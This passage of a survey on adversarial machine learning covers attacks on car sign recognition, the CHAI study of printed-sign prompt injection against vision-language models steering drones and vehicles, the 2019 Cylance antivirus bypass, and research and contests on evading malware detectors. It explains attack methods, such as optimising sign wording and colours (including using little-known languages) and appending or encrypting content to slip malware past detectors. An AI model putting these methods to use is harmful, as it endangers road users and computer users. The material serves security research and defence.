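Each of those tests covered only one maker's cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent models from different makers. They borrowed or rented the cars, informed the makers of the results and agreed not to reveal which models they had tested. They therefore list five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), one of which they did not test.

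Wang and colleagues selected three attacks that hide a sign from a detector and that had transferred between research models. One was the Eykholt group's 2018 sticker attack on YOLO v2, and another came from *Seeing isn't Believing*. The third, by Jia and colleagues (2022), had fooled one commercial car of an undisclosed model. None of the three groups had published its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original researchers. They computed each attack separately against YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, then printed the results.

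One car could recognise only stop signs, two could recognise only speed limit signs and one could recognise both. The researchers tried both versions of all three attacks on each of these five pairs of car and sign, making 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on sunny afternoons on the roof of a parking structure. An attack succeeded if the display did not show the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. The cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

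| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 |

The Eykholt group's attack computed against Faster R-CNN and the *Seeing isn't Believing* attack computed against YOLO v5 were the only ones that succeeded. Each hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs, but neither hid the speed limit sign from that car. The attack by Jia and colleagues had transferred best between research models but failed on every car.

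The overall success rate was 6.67%, though one popular car was more vulnerable than the research models. Wang and colleagues could not examine its software to find out why. They suggest that the maker may have tuned the software to avoid false alarms or may be using an older design.

They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because the figure counts every car sold by all five brands on the list, including the one they did not test, and assumes that each brand uses the same system in all its models.

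### How a car's memory changes the odds

The low success rate may be partly due to a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization. Once a car recognises a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has passed that point. To test for this, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds and took the sign away. They waited for up to a minute, then drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars responded in every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for less than three seconds.

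Such a car stores a sign after recognizing it once, so an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the car throughout its approach, while one who wants a false sign to appear has to succeed only once.

Suppose that a car examines 20 frames as it approaches, that the results are independent, and that it stores a sign after a single detection. An attack that hides the sign with 90% success per frame hides it in all 20 with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. An attack that makes a false sign appear with only 10% success per frame succeeds in at least one frame with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%.

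Real systems use stricter rules. For example, a carmaker can require a sign to be visible for a minimum time before the car stores it, so a single false detection may have no effect. Neighbouring frames also look alike, so an attack that fails in one frame will often fail in the next.

Wang and colleagues account for the minimum time in two system-level measures, which estimate what the whole car would do from an attack's success in individual frames. They take the distance $d$ from which a detector can recognise the sign, divide it into $n$ stretches and measure the share of frames in which the attack succeeds on each stretch. A car moving at speed $v$ that needs time $t$ to store a sign has $d/(vt)$ opportunities to do so on the way. The estimated success rates for hiding a sign (SysHA) and making one appear (SysAA) are

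$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(f_{HA}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}, \qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 - f_{AA}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}.$$

Here $f_{HA}^{\,i}$ and $f_{AA}^{\,i}$ are the frame-level success rates of the hiding and appearing attacks on stretch $i$. The exponent divides the opportunities equally among the stretches. With five opportunities and a frame-level success rate of 50% on every stretch, a hiding attack succeeds about 3% of the time and an appearing attack about 97%.

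Averaging over frames obscures this difference. If an attack always fails during the first half of the approach and always succeeds during the second, its average success rate is 50%. At the system level, the same attack succeeds 100% of the time if it makes a fake sign appear, but 0% of the time if it hides a real one, because the car stores the real sign during the first half.

The researchers then printed the three hiding attacks on stop signs and tested them outdoors against the research detectors the attacks were computed for. They averaged the system-level rates over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

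| Hiding attack | Average frame-level success | System-level success |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The Eykholt group's attack worked in nearly every frame from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that remembers signs could detect and store the sign over that short stretch. When the researchers transferred the three attacks to six other research detectors, the average success rate was 39.1% at frame level but only 12.6% at system level.

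*Seeing isn't Believing* describes a hiding attack and an appearing attack. On the detector the researchers used to compute the attacks, hiding succeeded in about three times as many frames as appearing, but its system-level success rate was lower, at 45.1% compared with 87.6%. On the six other detectors, the system-level rates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

Memory cannot explain all the failed attacks on real cars. The one car that did not store signs also displayed its stop sign correctly in every attack, so some of the attacks probably failed to transfer. The slow driving may also have made hiding signs harder. By the formula, a car that can recognise a sign from 30 metres and needs one second to store it has about 13 chances to store it at 5 mph but about two at 30 mph. The same attacks might therefore hide signs more often at normal speeds.

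Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) supports their prediction that false signs are easier to produce. It reports tests of an attack called DiffSign on two production cars from leading brands. The researchers drove past each false sign ten times on a sunny afternoon and cleared the car's memory between runs. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "Children Crossing" sign in 97% of runs overall. The researchers judged success by what the display showed, not by whether the car slowed down.

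### Printed words as instructions

Some experimental drones and vehicles use a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and replies in text. The reply can be a command such as "stop", which other software carries out. Developers hope these models will handle rare situations better than systems trained on a fixed set of signs and objects.

Because the model can read, an attacker can use a printed sign as a prompt injection, which is text placed in a language model's input to make the model treat it as an instruction. In *CHAI* (Command Hijacking against Embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested such signs on several of these systems.

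A sign with a command on it does not always mislead a driving system. In one example, the system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign telling it to go, but instructed the car to drive on when researchers changed only the sign's colours.

They therefore searched for wording and appearance together. A second language model proposed short phrases, the researchers tested them on the target model, and the results guided the next proposals. A search program then tried combinations of phrase and colour and concentrated on those that worked best. Formally, the search looks for the sign design $\pi$ that solves

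$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\, f\big(p,\, g(I_i;\pi)\big) = y_i^t \,\right],$$

where $g(I_i;\pi)$ is picture $I_i$ with the sign added, $p$ is the operator's instruction to the model $f$, and $y_i^t$ is the reply the attacker wants. The sum counts the pictures in which the sign works. As with Athalye and colleagues' average over views, this favours a design that works in many pictures over one that fits a single picture. The attack needs only the model's replies, but Burbano and colleagues assume that the attacker also knows the operator's instruction.

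The researchers tested two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the first, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. In the second, DriveLM, a driving system, had to choose an action from camera images, for example at a crossing with pedestrians. In the third, CloudTrack, a tracking system for drones, had to find a particular police car. The table shows the share of replies that matched the attacker's goal on images the search had not used.

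| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| DriveLM | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| CloudTrack | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

GPT-4o made fewer mistakes than InternVL without a sign but was more vulnerable to the attack. Burbano and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o's better reading of text. InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even without a sign, so on DriveLM the sign raised the rate of that answer by only 18 percentage points.

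Both the wording and the colours affected the success rate. On the landing task with GPT-4o, with the pictures used in the search, well-chosen wording in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, optimised colours with poorly chosen wording 6.3%, and the full method 72.8%. Designing a separate sign for each picture raised success to 84.4%, but those signs succeeded 48.4% of the time in new pictures.

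In a physical test, the researchers printed the signs on paper and put a small robot car behind another robot that blocked its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly told the car to proceed in 4.3% of cases. This error rate rose to 87.8% with a sign on the blocking robot and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. InternVL's error rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively.

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation included the robot ahead and the risk of a collision, but treated the sign as an indication that it was safe to move forward. The attack changed the decision without hiding the obstacle. Making a detector more resistant to adversarial stickers would not prevent this kind of error.

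People nearby can also read the sign and might remove it. An attacker could reduce this risk by choosing a language that few passers-by understand, since signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked on DriveLM in the researchers' examples.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations and recorded driving images, and none of it comes from a production car. In a simulated flight, a sign diverted the drone to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs, but without the sign the drone always chose the safe one. The researchers tested general-purpose models rather than ones trained specifically for driving, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so the rates may not apply to newer systems.

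Burbano and colleagues did not test any defences. They suggest filtering for instructions in the picture or the model's reply, and training models to resist such signs. A robot that ignored all text would be safe from the attack, but it would also ignore a road worker's sign. Obeying only authenticated instructions might work in a home with a few known users, but a car on a public street has to respond to strangers.

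## Text appended to malware in the 2019 Cylance antivirus bypass

Antivirus software receives an altered file exactly as the attacker made it, without the changes in light and angle that weaken an altered road sign. In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, reported that they could get most malware past CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product, by adding text from a video game to the end of each file. The malware's code stayed the same and still ran.

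### How CylancePROTECT scored files

Traditional antivirus software relies on signatures, which are pieces of code or data unique to a known malicious program, so vendors have to write new ones as new malware appears. Cylance relied mainly on machine learning and said its product could detect malicious files two years before anyone created them. BlackBerry bought the company in 2019 for $1.4 billion, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). Ryan Permeh, Cylance's founder and chief scientist, told Vice that the company trained its model on about a billion files and retrained it roughly every six months. He said the product also used signatures and fixed rules, but that the model took precedence.

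The model was a static malware detector, meaning that it judged a program file from its contents without running it. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how it worked. The software measured properties of the file, such as its date stamp and the number of sections in it, and converted them into a list of 7,000 features, $x$. It then computed a score $s$ in three steps:

$$s = \sigma_3\big(C\,\sigma_2(B\,\sigma_1(A x))\big).$$

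The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ are tables of weights. Multiplying by $A$ turns the 7,000 features into 256 weighted sums, multiplying by $B$ turns those into another 256, and multiplying by $C$ leaves a single number. The functions $\sigma_1$, $\sigma_2$ and $\sigma_3$ map each result into a limited range. The final score was between −1 and 1, and the product logged it on a scale from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). An attacker therefore wanted to raise the score.

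A separate mechanism could override the model. Cylance had stored profiles of a few dozen families of programs as exceptions. If a file's features were within a threshold distance of a profile, the software treated the file as a member of that family and applied the exception. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added the exceptions to correct mistakes the model kept making.

### Why text from a game raised the score

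The researchers studied the product's code and logs, along with Cylance's patents and public talks. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, said in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post together took about a week.

The researchers first considered disguising malware as one of the exceptions, but the software compared files with the exceptions using thousands of features, some of which were very hard to change. They then looked for features that were easy to change and strongly affected the score. Many of the model's features depended on strings, the pieces of text in a program file, such as error messages. The software compared each file's strings with a stored list and adjusted the features whenever it found a match.

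One of the exception profiles was named after a popular online game, and Skylight Cyber suspected that Cylance had also retrained the model to recognise that game as harmless. If so, the model might give too much weight to the game's text. When the researchers added some of that text to known malware, the scores rose sharply.

The attack worked because the model looked for strings anywhere in the file, whether or not the program used them. Windows does not execute text added after the end of a program, so the malware behaved as before. The file kept all its suspicious features, but the game's text outweighed them. Spammers had used the same trick against early filters. Both attacks exploited what Ilyas and colleagues call useful but non-robust features.

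One of the test files was Mimikatz, a hacking tool that extracts passwords from Windows. The researchers had changed a single byte, and CylancePROTECT still recognised the file as malicious, with a score of −852. When they appended the game's text, the score rose to +999. Vice reports slightly different scores for Mimikatz, −799 and +998. It also reports that WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals around the world in 2017, went from −1000 to +545.

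SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution* states as fact that the exceptions caused the model's bias. The scores show that the model favoured the game's text, but the researchers had only inferred the cause. Permeh told Vice it was "entirely possible" that training had led the model to overestimate how strongly some attributes indicated a good file.

### Conflicting success rates

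The researchers tested ten malicious programs that the Center for Internet Security had listed as the most common in May 2019, then 384 malicious files from online collections. Several outlets reported the results, including SecurityWeek in *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes notes on security flaws, also gives two success rates in its note VU#489481, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). One comes from earlier reports and the other from Cylance.

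| Source of the figure | Files tested | Share that evaded detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | 10 | 100% |
| SecurityWeek, on Skylight's test | 384 | Over 83% |
| Vice, on Skylight's test | 384 | About 84% |
| Skylight Cyber, with the text added several times | 384 | 88.54% |
| CERT/CC, repeating a reported figure | Not given | About 85% |
| Cylance's internal tests, as told to CERT/CC | Not given | 50% |

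Most of the variation in Skylight's own figures comes from how many times the researchers added the text. The figures from SecurityWeek and Vice both match 321 or 322 of the 384 files evading detection. Adding the text repeatedly raised the number to 340, which some outlets rounded up to "almost 90%". The perfect result on ten files is consistent with these rates, since all ten would evade detection about 17% of the time if each had an independent 84% chance of doing so.

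Cylance's 50% figure is harder to compare because the company published neither its files nor its method. It may have used different malware, added the text only once or counted files that another part of the product caught. CERT/CC concluded that an attacker would need little effort at either rate. For example, an attacker with five malicious programs, each with an independent 50% chance of evading the detector, would get at least one through 97% of the time.

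### Cylance's response

Skylight Cyber published its findings on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance first, although it withheld the game's name and the appended text. Larry Loeb called this "completely irresponsible" in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (2019). Security researchers normally give a maker time to prepare a fix before publishing. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and his colleague Shahar Zini had not considered the bypass a software vulnerability. They later gave Cylance the technical details.

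Cylance confirmed the problem the same day. On 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced a fix in three parts:

- The parser, which extracts features from a file, gained controls to detect tampering and keep it from affecting the score.
- The model gained a way to detect when certain features had become disproportionately heavy.
- The company removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

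The company had already applied the fix to its cloud-based scoring and planned to update the software on customers' computers over the next few days. CERT/CC wrote that products that had connected to Cylance's services since 21 July should have installed the patch automatically.

Cylance disputed Skylight's description of the bypass as universal, saying that it evaded only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The bypass was not literally universal, since at least 44 of the 384 files failed to get through. But in Cylance's own tests it succeeded 50% of the time, so the circumstances were not rare. Skylight had also run altered malware on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, and none of the product's other defences stopped it.

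Ashkenazy doubted that a quick fix could remove the underlying bias. He told SearchSecurity that Cylance could soon block the known text, but that attackers would easily get round this. A full solution would require the company to choose new features, depend much less on strings, retrain the model and test it thoroughly. He also told Vice that the model favoured games because Cylance had been getting false positives on them, so removing the bias could bring the false positives back. Permeh thought retraining would not take long.

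Cylance asked SE Labs, an independent testing company, to check the updated product. SE Labs altered common malware with Skylight's technique and with others that attackers might try. BlackBerry Cylance's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product detected every altered file. This is good evidence that the original trick no longer worked, but the announcement does not give the number of files or the false-positive rate, so readers cannot tell whether the fix caused more false alarms.

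The tests covered CylancePROTECT, the version for businesses. On 7 September, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on the home version, Cylance Smart Antivirus, and that the company had been unable to check the business version. In the same update, it published the game's name and the appended text.

BlackBerry Cylance continued to defend machine learning as the most effective tool against malware and said that nearly all security companies had adopted it. It argued that models need periodic retraining and that its cloud system let it distribute improvements quickly. It also pointed to its other defences, such as controls on scripts and memory.

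The researchers recommended using machine learning mainly for unknown files and checking its results with older methods. Hyrum Anderson, chief scientist at the security company Endgame, similarly said in Mello's *When machine learning is hacked* that signatures detect known malware families almost perfectly, with almost no false positives, and should be used alongside machine learning. Mimikatz and WannaCry were well known by 2019, so a signature that could overrule the model might have caught them despite the added text.

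### What CERT/CC expected after the patch

Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder wrote the CERT/CC note, which appeared on 1 August. They expected the patch to stop the specific text that Skylight had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find. But they saw the bypass as an instance of a common weakness in machine learning, in which models rely too heavily on particular details of their input, and they did not expect an easy solution.

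Cylance had removed the features "most susceptible to tampering", but an attacker might still manipulate some of those that remained. Spring and Householder thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" gave attackers enough room to fool the model, because it was a neural network like those that researchers had fooled in face recognition and self-driving cars. They also thought that attackers could use Skylight's method of recovering a model's features against other security products that used machine learning.

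The comparison with images is the weakest part of the argument, because changes are more likely to break a program than a picture. CERT/CC acknowledged this, citing some evidence that attackers could disguise network traffic despite its strict structure, but it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files limited them. Such evidence did exist, as Biggio and colleagues had evaded PDF detectors in 2013, and by 2018 researchers had altered Windows programs to evade research detectors.

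SE Labs' results are some evidence against the prediction, since its additional techniques also failed. But Cylance's announcement doesn't mention an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Such an attack would have required studying the patched model, as Skylight had studied the original, and looking for other features to exploit.

CERT/CC therefore advised customers to install the patch and add other layers of protection, such as scanning files at the email server. It told developers of security products to keep signatures and rules alongside machine learning and to test their models with published attack tools.

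### Whether a learned bias is a software vulnerability

Cylance, CERT/CC and the US government regarded the bypass as a software vulnerability, but Skylight did not. On 2 August the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert, *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), that pointed users to the patch. Positive Technologies' *PT-2019-3396 · Cylance · Cylanceprotect* (2019) classed the problem as insufficient input validation, a common kind of programming error, and rated its severity 7.6 out of 10.

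The disagreement depends partly on how "vulnerability" is defined. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) uses CERT/CC's definition, a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate a security policy. The cause can be a design decision as well as a coding mistake. The bypass meets this definition because the product's purpose was to keep malware from running.

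Labelling a flaw a vulnerability has practical effects because many organisations track vulnerabilities by their identifiers in a shared international catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). US federal agencies generally interpret an order to patch all known vulnerabilities as covering only those with a CVE identifier. CERT/CC's note on Cylance lists no identifier, but NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* records one for a similar problem in Proofpoint's email filter. That filter put its scores in email headers, so an attacker could collect them, build a copy of the model and use the copy to write malicious emails that scored well.

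Spring and colleagues quote rules from 2020 under which an issue must count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. Cylance had used the word "vulnerability" in its own statement, so the bypass would have met that condition.

The remedy for the wider weakness is less clear. In March 2020 CERT/CC published a note that treats misclassification as a flaw in gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution and recommended adversarial training and other layers of defence. Spring and colleagues applied the standard severity formula to the flaw and got the maximum score of 10, which they thought was probably unreasonable. Nobody owns gradient descent, so no company is responsible for fixing it. Some of CERT/CC's analysts preferred to list the flaw as a category of weakness, comparable to a type of programming error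 rather than a single bug.

A trained model is easier to fit into the existing system because it has a version and usually an owner who can replace it. Apple, for example, fixed a catalogued flaw in Face ID by improving its machine-learning models. But Spring and colleagues point out that every trained model was still vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. If each one received an identifier, every new machine-learning product would go on sale with a known vulnerability that its maker could not fully fix.

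## Changing malware so that it still runs in research detectors and contests

The text that Skylight Cyber added to malware did not affect how the malware ran, but most other changes to a program can break it. Researchers have therefore worked out which changes leave malware working and tried them on detectors with published designs. Outsiders attempted the same task in public contests from 2019 to 2021.

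### Why a program is harder to alter than an image

An attacker can apply a computed change directly to an image, because each pixel can take any value from 0 to 255 regardless of the others and the result is still an image. The bytes of a program, however, depend on one another. The header of a Windows program lists where each section begins and how long it is, and instructions refer to other places in the file by position, so a single misplaced byte can break these references.

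*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes attacks on a detector's features from attacks on the file. Let $\varphi$ be the function that turns a file $z$ into a list of features $x$. A feature-level attack looks for a change $\delta$ such that the classifier labels $x + \delta$ harmless. A file-level attack needs a change $T$ to the file, and usually no formula can turn a list of features back into a working program.

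Even an attacker who knows which features to change will normally change others by accident. To add a call to a Windows function, for example, the attacker may also have to add valid parameters and a reference to the library that contains the function. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features, $\eta$. With $g$ as the malware score, the attacker's problem becomes

$$\min_{T} \; g(\varphi(T(z))), \quad \text{where } \varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta + \eta.$$

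Suppose a file scores +1.0 and the planned change would lower the score by 1.5, enough to evade the detector. If the side effects raise the score by 0.8, the real file scores +0.3 and the detector still catches it. The attacker generally cannot compute $\eta$ in advance, so file-level attacks involve a lot of trial and error.

The change $T$ also has to meet four constraints:

- **Available transformations:** the attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding content but not removing it.
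- **Preserved semantics:** the altered program must still do what the original did. No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so researchers check this with tests.
- **Plausibility:** the file should look genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** the change must survive any processing that comes before the classifier, such as the removal of code that never runs.

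Text at the end of a file easily meets the first two constraints but fails the last if the detector discards unused bytes.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a file-level attack can exist only if a feature-level attack exists under the corresponding limits. A feature-level attack does not guarantee a file-level one, so a paper that alters only lists of features has not shown that anyone could build malware with those features.

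The researchers then built malicious apps to evade DREBIN, a detector for Android apps that computes a weighted sum over the components an app contains. Using about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they transplanted working code from harmless apps into malicious ones and arranged for it never to run. They assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector. Excluding cases where the transplant software crashed, every altered app evaded the detector it was built against, whether that was DREBIN or a hardened version of it. The researchers also installed and ran the altered apps on an emulator, although such a check cannot explore everything an app does.

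The hardened detector spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker must change more features. This made little practical difference, because changing more features did not require much larger changes to the app. Most transplants took under 100 seconds. The detector's designers had judged its strength by the number of features an attacker must change, and so overestimated it.

### Raw bytes and decision trees

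Most research on Windows programs uses two static detectors. One of them, MalConv, designed by Raff and colleagues, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, up to about the first two million. A byte's numerical value is only a code, so the network first replaces each byte with eight numbers from a table it learned in training. Later layers scan these numbers for patterns and output the probability that the file is malware.

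The other detector uses EMBER, a collection that the security company Endgame released in 2018 with features from more than a million Windows files. EMBER describes each file with 2,381 numerical features that people chose in advance, such as its size, the functions it imports, the frequency of each byte value and counts of its text strings. A series of decision trees scores the file. Each tree applies yes-or-no tests to the features and adds a correction to the total from the trees before it. The score changes in jumps, so an attacker has no gradient to follow.

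MalConv has a gradient except at the lookup table that turns each byte into eight numbers, because one byte can't change gradually into another. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018) got around this by computing which way the eight numbers should move to evade detection, then choosing a byte whose entry in the table lay roughly in that direction. They changed only bytes added at the end of the file, so the malware still worked.

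The researchers tested 200 malicious files and added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each, at most 1% of what the network read. About 60% of the files evaded detection. Random bytes had little effect, just as random noise has little effect on image classifiers. They had trained their own copy of MalConv on fewer files than its designers used and halved the length of its input, and both choices may have made it easier to fool. On the other hand, the end of a file is a poor place to attack, because the network was most sensitive to the first bytes. Those include the header, which is hard to change safely.

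### Searching for harmless content to add

Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, needed no gradient and so could attack both detectors. Their method adds pieces of harmless programs to malware and searches for the best mixture. Let $s$ list how much of each piece to add, and let $x \oplus s$ be the resulting file. The search solves

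$$\min_{s} \; f(x \oplus s) + \lambda\, C(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q \le T.$$

Here $f$ is the detector's malware score, $C(s)$ is the number of bytes added, $q$ is the number of queries and $T$ is the maximum number of queries the attacker can make. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours small additions. A genetic algorithm starts with ten random mixtures, keeps those that do best, combines them, makes a few random changes and repeats.

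The researchers modified 500 malicious files by adding the harmless content either at the end or in new sections. The table shows the share of these files that the detectors still caught. For attacks where the attacker could see the detector's scores, the figures come from the search with the weakest penalty on size.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Queries | EMBER trees | MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
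| None | – | – | 95% | 69% |
| Content at the end | Score | 500 | 28% | 6% |
| Content in new sections | Score | 500 | 14% | 4% |
| Content in new sections | Label only | 500 | 21% | 4% |
| Content in new sections | Label only | 30 | 31% | 4% |

Hiding the detector's score and showing attackers only its label barely helped the defence. Adding enough harmless content usually gets a file past the detector by itself, and the search can then trim the additions while checking that the label stays the same. The new sections that got most files past the EMBER trees were large, averaging about 1.2 megabytes. With the strongest penalty on size, they averaged 356 kilobytes, but the trees caught 57% of the files.

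Both detectors flagged between 3% and 4% of harmless files before the attack. A commercial product's threshold would have flagged fewer harmless files but let even more malware through.

Demetrio and colleagues also uploaded 200 files to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with about 70 antivirus engines. On average, 46.6 engines detected the original malware and 34.5 detected the versions altered to fool the EMBER trees. Adding 50 kilobytes of random data alone reduced the average to 40.8, so part of the drop did not come from imitating harmless programs. Results varied widely between products. One product's detection rate fell from 93.5% to 85.5% with random data and to 30.5% with the attack. Another's fell from 85% to 46% with random data and hardly any further with the attack.

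The second pattern suggests a product that relied partly on exact matches with known files. Adding anything to a file changes its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, so the file no longer matches its entry in a list of known malware. These results date from 2020 and cover engines that scanned an uploaded file. Demetrio and colleagues did not expect the attack to work on systems that run a program and monitor its behaviour, because the attack leaves that behaviour unchanged.

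### Automating the choice of changes

Other researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions work. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* described an early system, with publicly released code, that chose a sequence of changes for each file. *MAB-Malware* (2020) compared this system with newer attacks on 5,000 malicious files and found that its success rate was almost the same when it chose changes at random as when it used learning.

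The newer system in that paper outperformed both the early one and the attack by Demetrio and colleagues. The label-only version of that attack evaded the two detectors at rates of 63.6% and 50.0%, whereas in its designers' own tests the attack had got nearly every file past MalConv. Evasion rates evidently depend heavily on which files are used and how the attack is set up. All of these systems predate language models that can write and edit code well, so they are a poor guide to what automated modification could achieve now.

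### The evasion contests

Endgame and the antivirus tester MRG Effitas launched the first Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition, a white-box contest, in August 2019. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, contestants received 50 malicious programs and had to alter them to evade three open-source detectors while keeping their original function. Contestants earned one point for each detector that a program evaded, up to a total of 150.

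The organisers ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what software does, to check that they still worked. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that the check at first marked some valid files as broken and some broken files as valid, and that some contestants wrongly believed for days that they had the top score. About 70 people registered, and 11 got past at least one detector.

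William Fleshman won by reaching 150 points a few hours before another contestant. According to the security company CrowdStrike, his files contained appended or inserted text. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* lists a provisional score of 133 points for Jakub Debski, an ESET employee. MRG Effitas found that ordinary antivirus signatures still caught most files that had data added at the end. Files with new sections were harder to catch, and some engines that detected the original malware missed them.

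The 2020 contest let participants submit detectors as well as attacks. A detector had to catch at least 90% of ordinary malware, flag no more than 1% of harmless files and answer within five seconds. Only two teams submitted detectors that qualified, and the organisers added a third based on EMBER. Attackers could see only the label each detector gave a file. If two attackers tied, the one who had used fewer queries would win.

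Quiring, Pirch and colleagues (2020) describe in *Against All Odds* how they built the winning detector, PEberus, from several models, a set of signatures and simple checks for misplaced data. It also kept a record of files it had judged malicious and flagged new ones that resembled them. PEberus labelled a file malware if any part flagged it, so an attacker had to evade every part at once.

Of the altered files that still worked and had evaded at least one detector, 23% evaded PEberus, 58% evaded the other team's detector and 94% evaded the EMBER baseline. Adding harmless content chosen by a genetic algorithm, which had evaded the EMBER trees in the laboratory, got no files past PEberus. Adding digital signatures made by the attacker got 18% past it.

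Only one team, Fabrício Ceschin and Marcus Botacin, got all 50 files past PEberus. They encrypted each malicious program, encoded the result and hid it inside another program that would unpack it when run. PEberus never ran files, so it had almost nothing malicious to examine. The pair used 741 queries and did most of their testing on their own models. They also knew one of the targets well, because they had submitted the detector that came second.

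Encrypting malware does not always help disguise it. When Demetrio and colleagues compressed harmless programs with a common packing tool, both MalConv and the EMBER trees rated them as more suspicious, probably because most packed files in the training data were malware. Ceschin and Botacin's final version used an encoding that did not look encrypted.

They became the winners only after the organisers corrected the results. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) explains that Ryan Reeves had overtaken them in the closing hours and was first announced as the winner. His write-up of his methods led the organisers to discover that, for the last five days, their system had accepted every altered file as working, even files that crashed. Reeves lost first place after the correction. Many researchers do not run the altered malware in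 their studies, and any broken files they counted as successes would inflate their success rates in the same way.

The contest ran again from 6 August to 17 September 2021, with a new track for phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords (Microsoft, *attack ai systems in machine learning evasion competition*, 2021). Web pages are easier to modify than malicious programs, so more people could take part (CUJO AI, *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*, 2021). In the malware contest, Mosquera reports coming second both as a defender and as an attacker (*amsqr at MLSEC-2021*). In 2022 the organisers dropped the malware track, kept the phishing track and added one for face recognition (CUJO AI, *MLSEC 2022*, 2022).

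### Detectors that added content cannot fool

One part of PEberus was a monotonic model, in which raising a feature can never lower the malware score:

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \le g(x').$$

Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF files could only increase feature values. Such an attack cannot succeed against a monotonic model, whose score never falls when a feature value rises, because a file that starts at or above the detection threshold stays there whatever the attacker adds. A neural network is monotonic if all its weights are zero or positive and each layer's output never falls as its input rises. Adding text from a game to a file could not then offset its malicious features, because the text could only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

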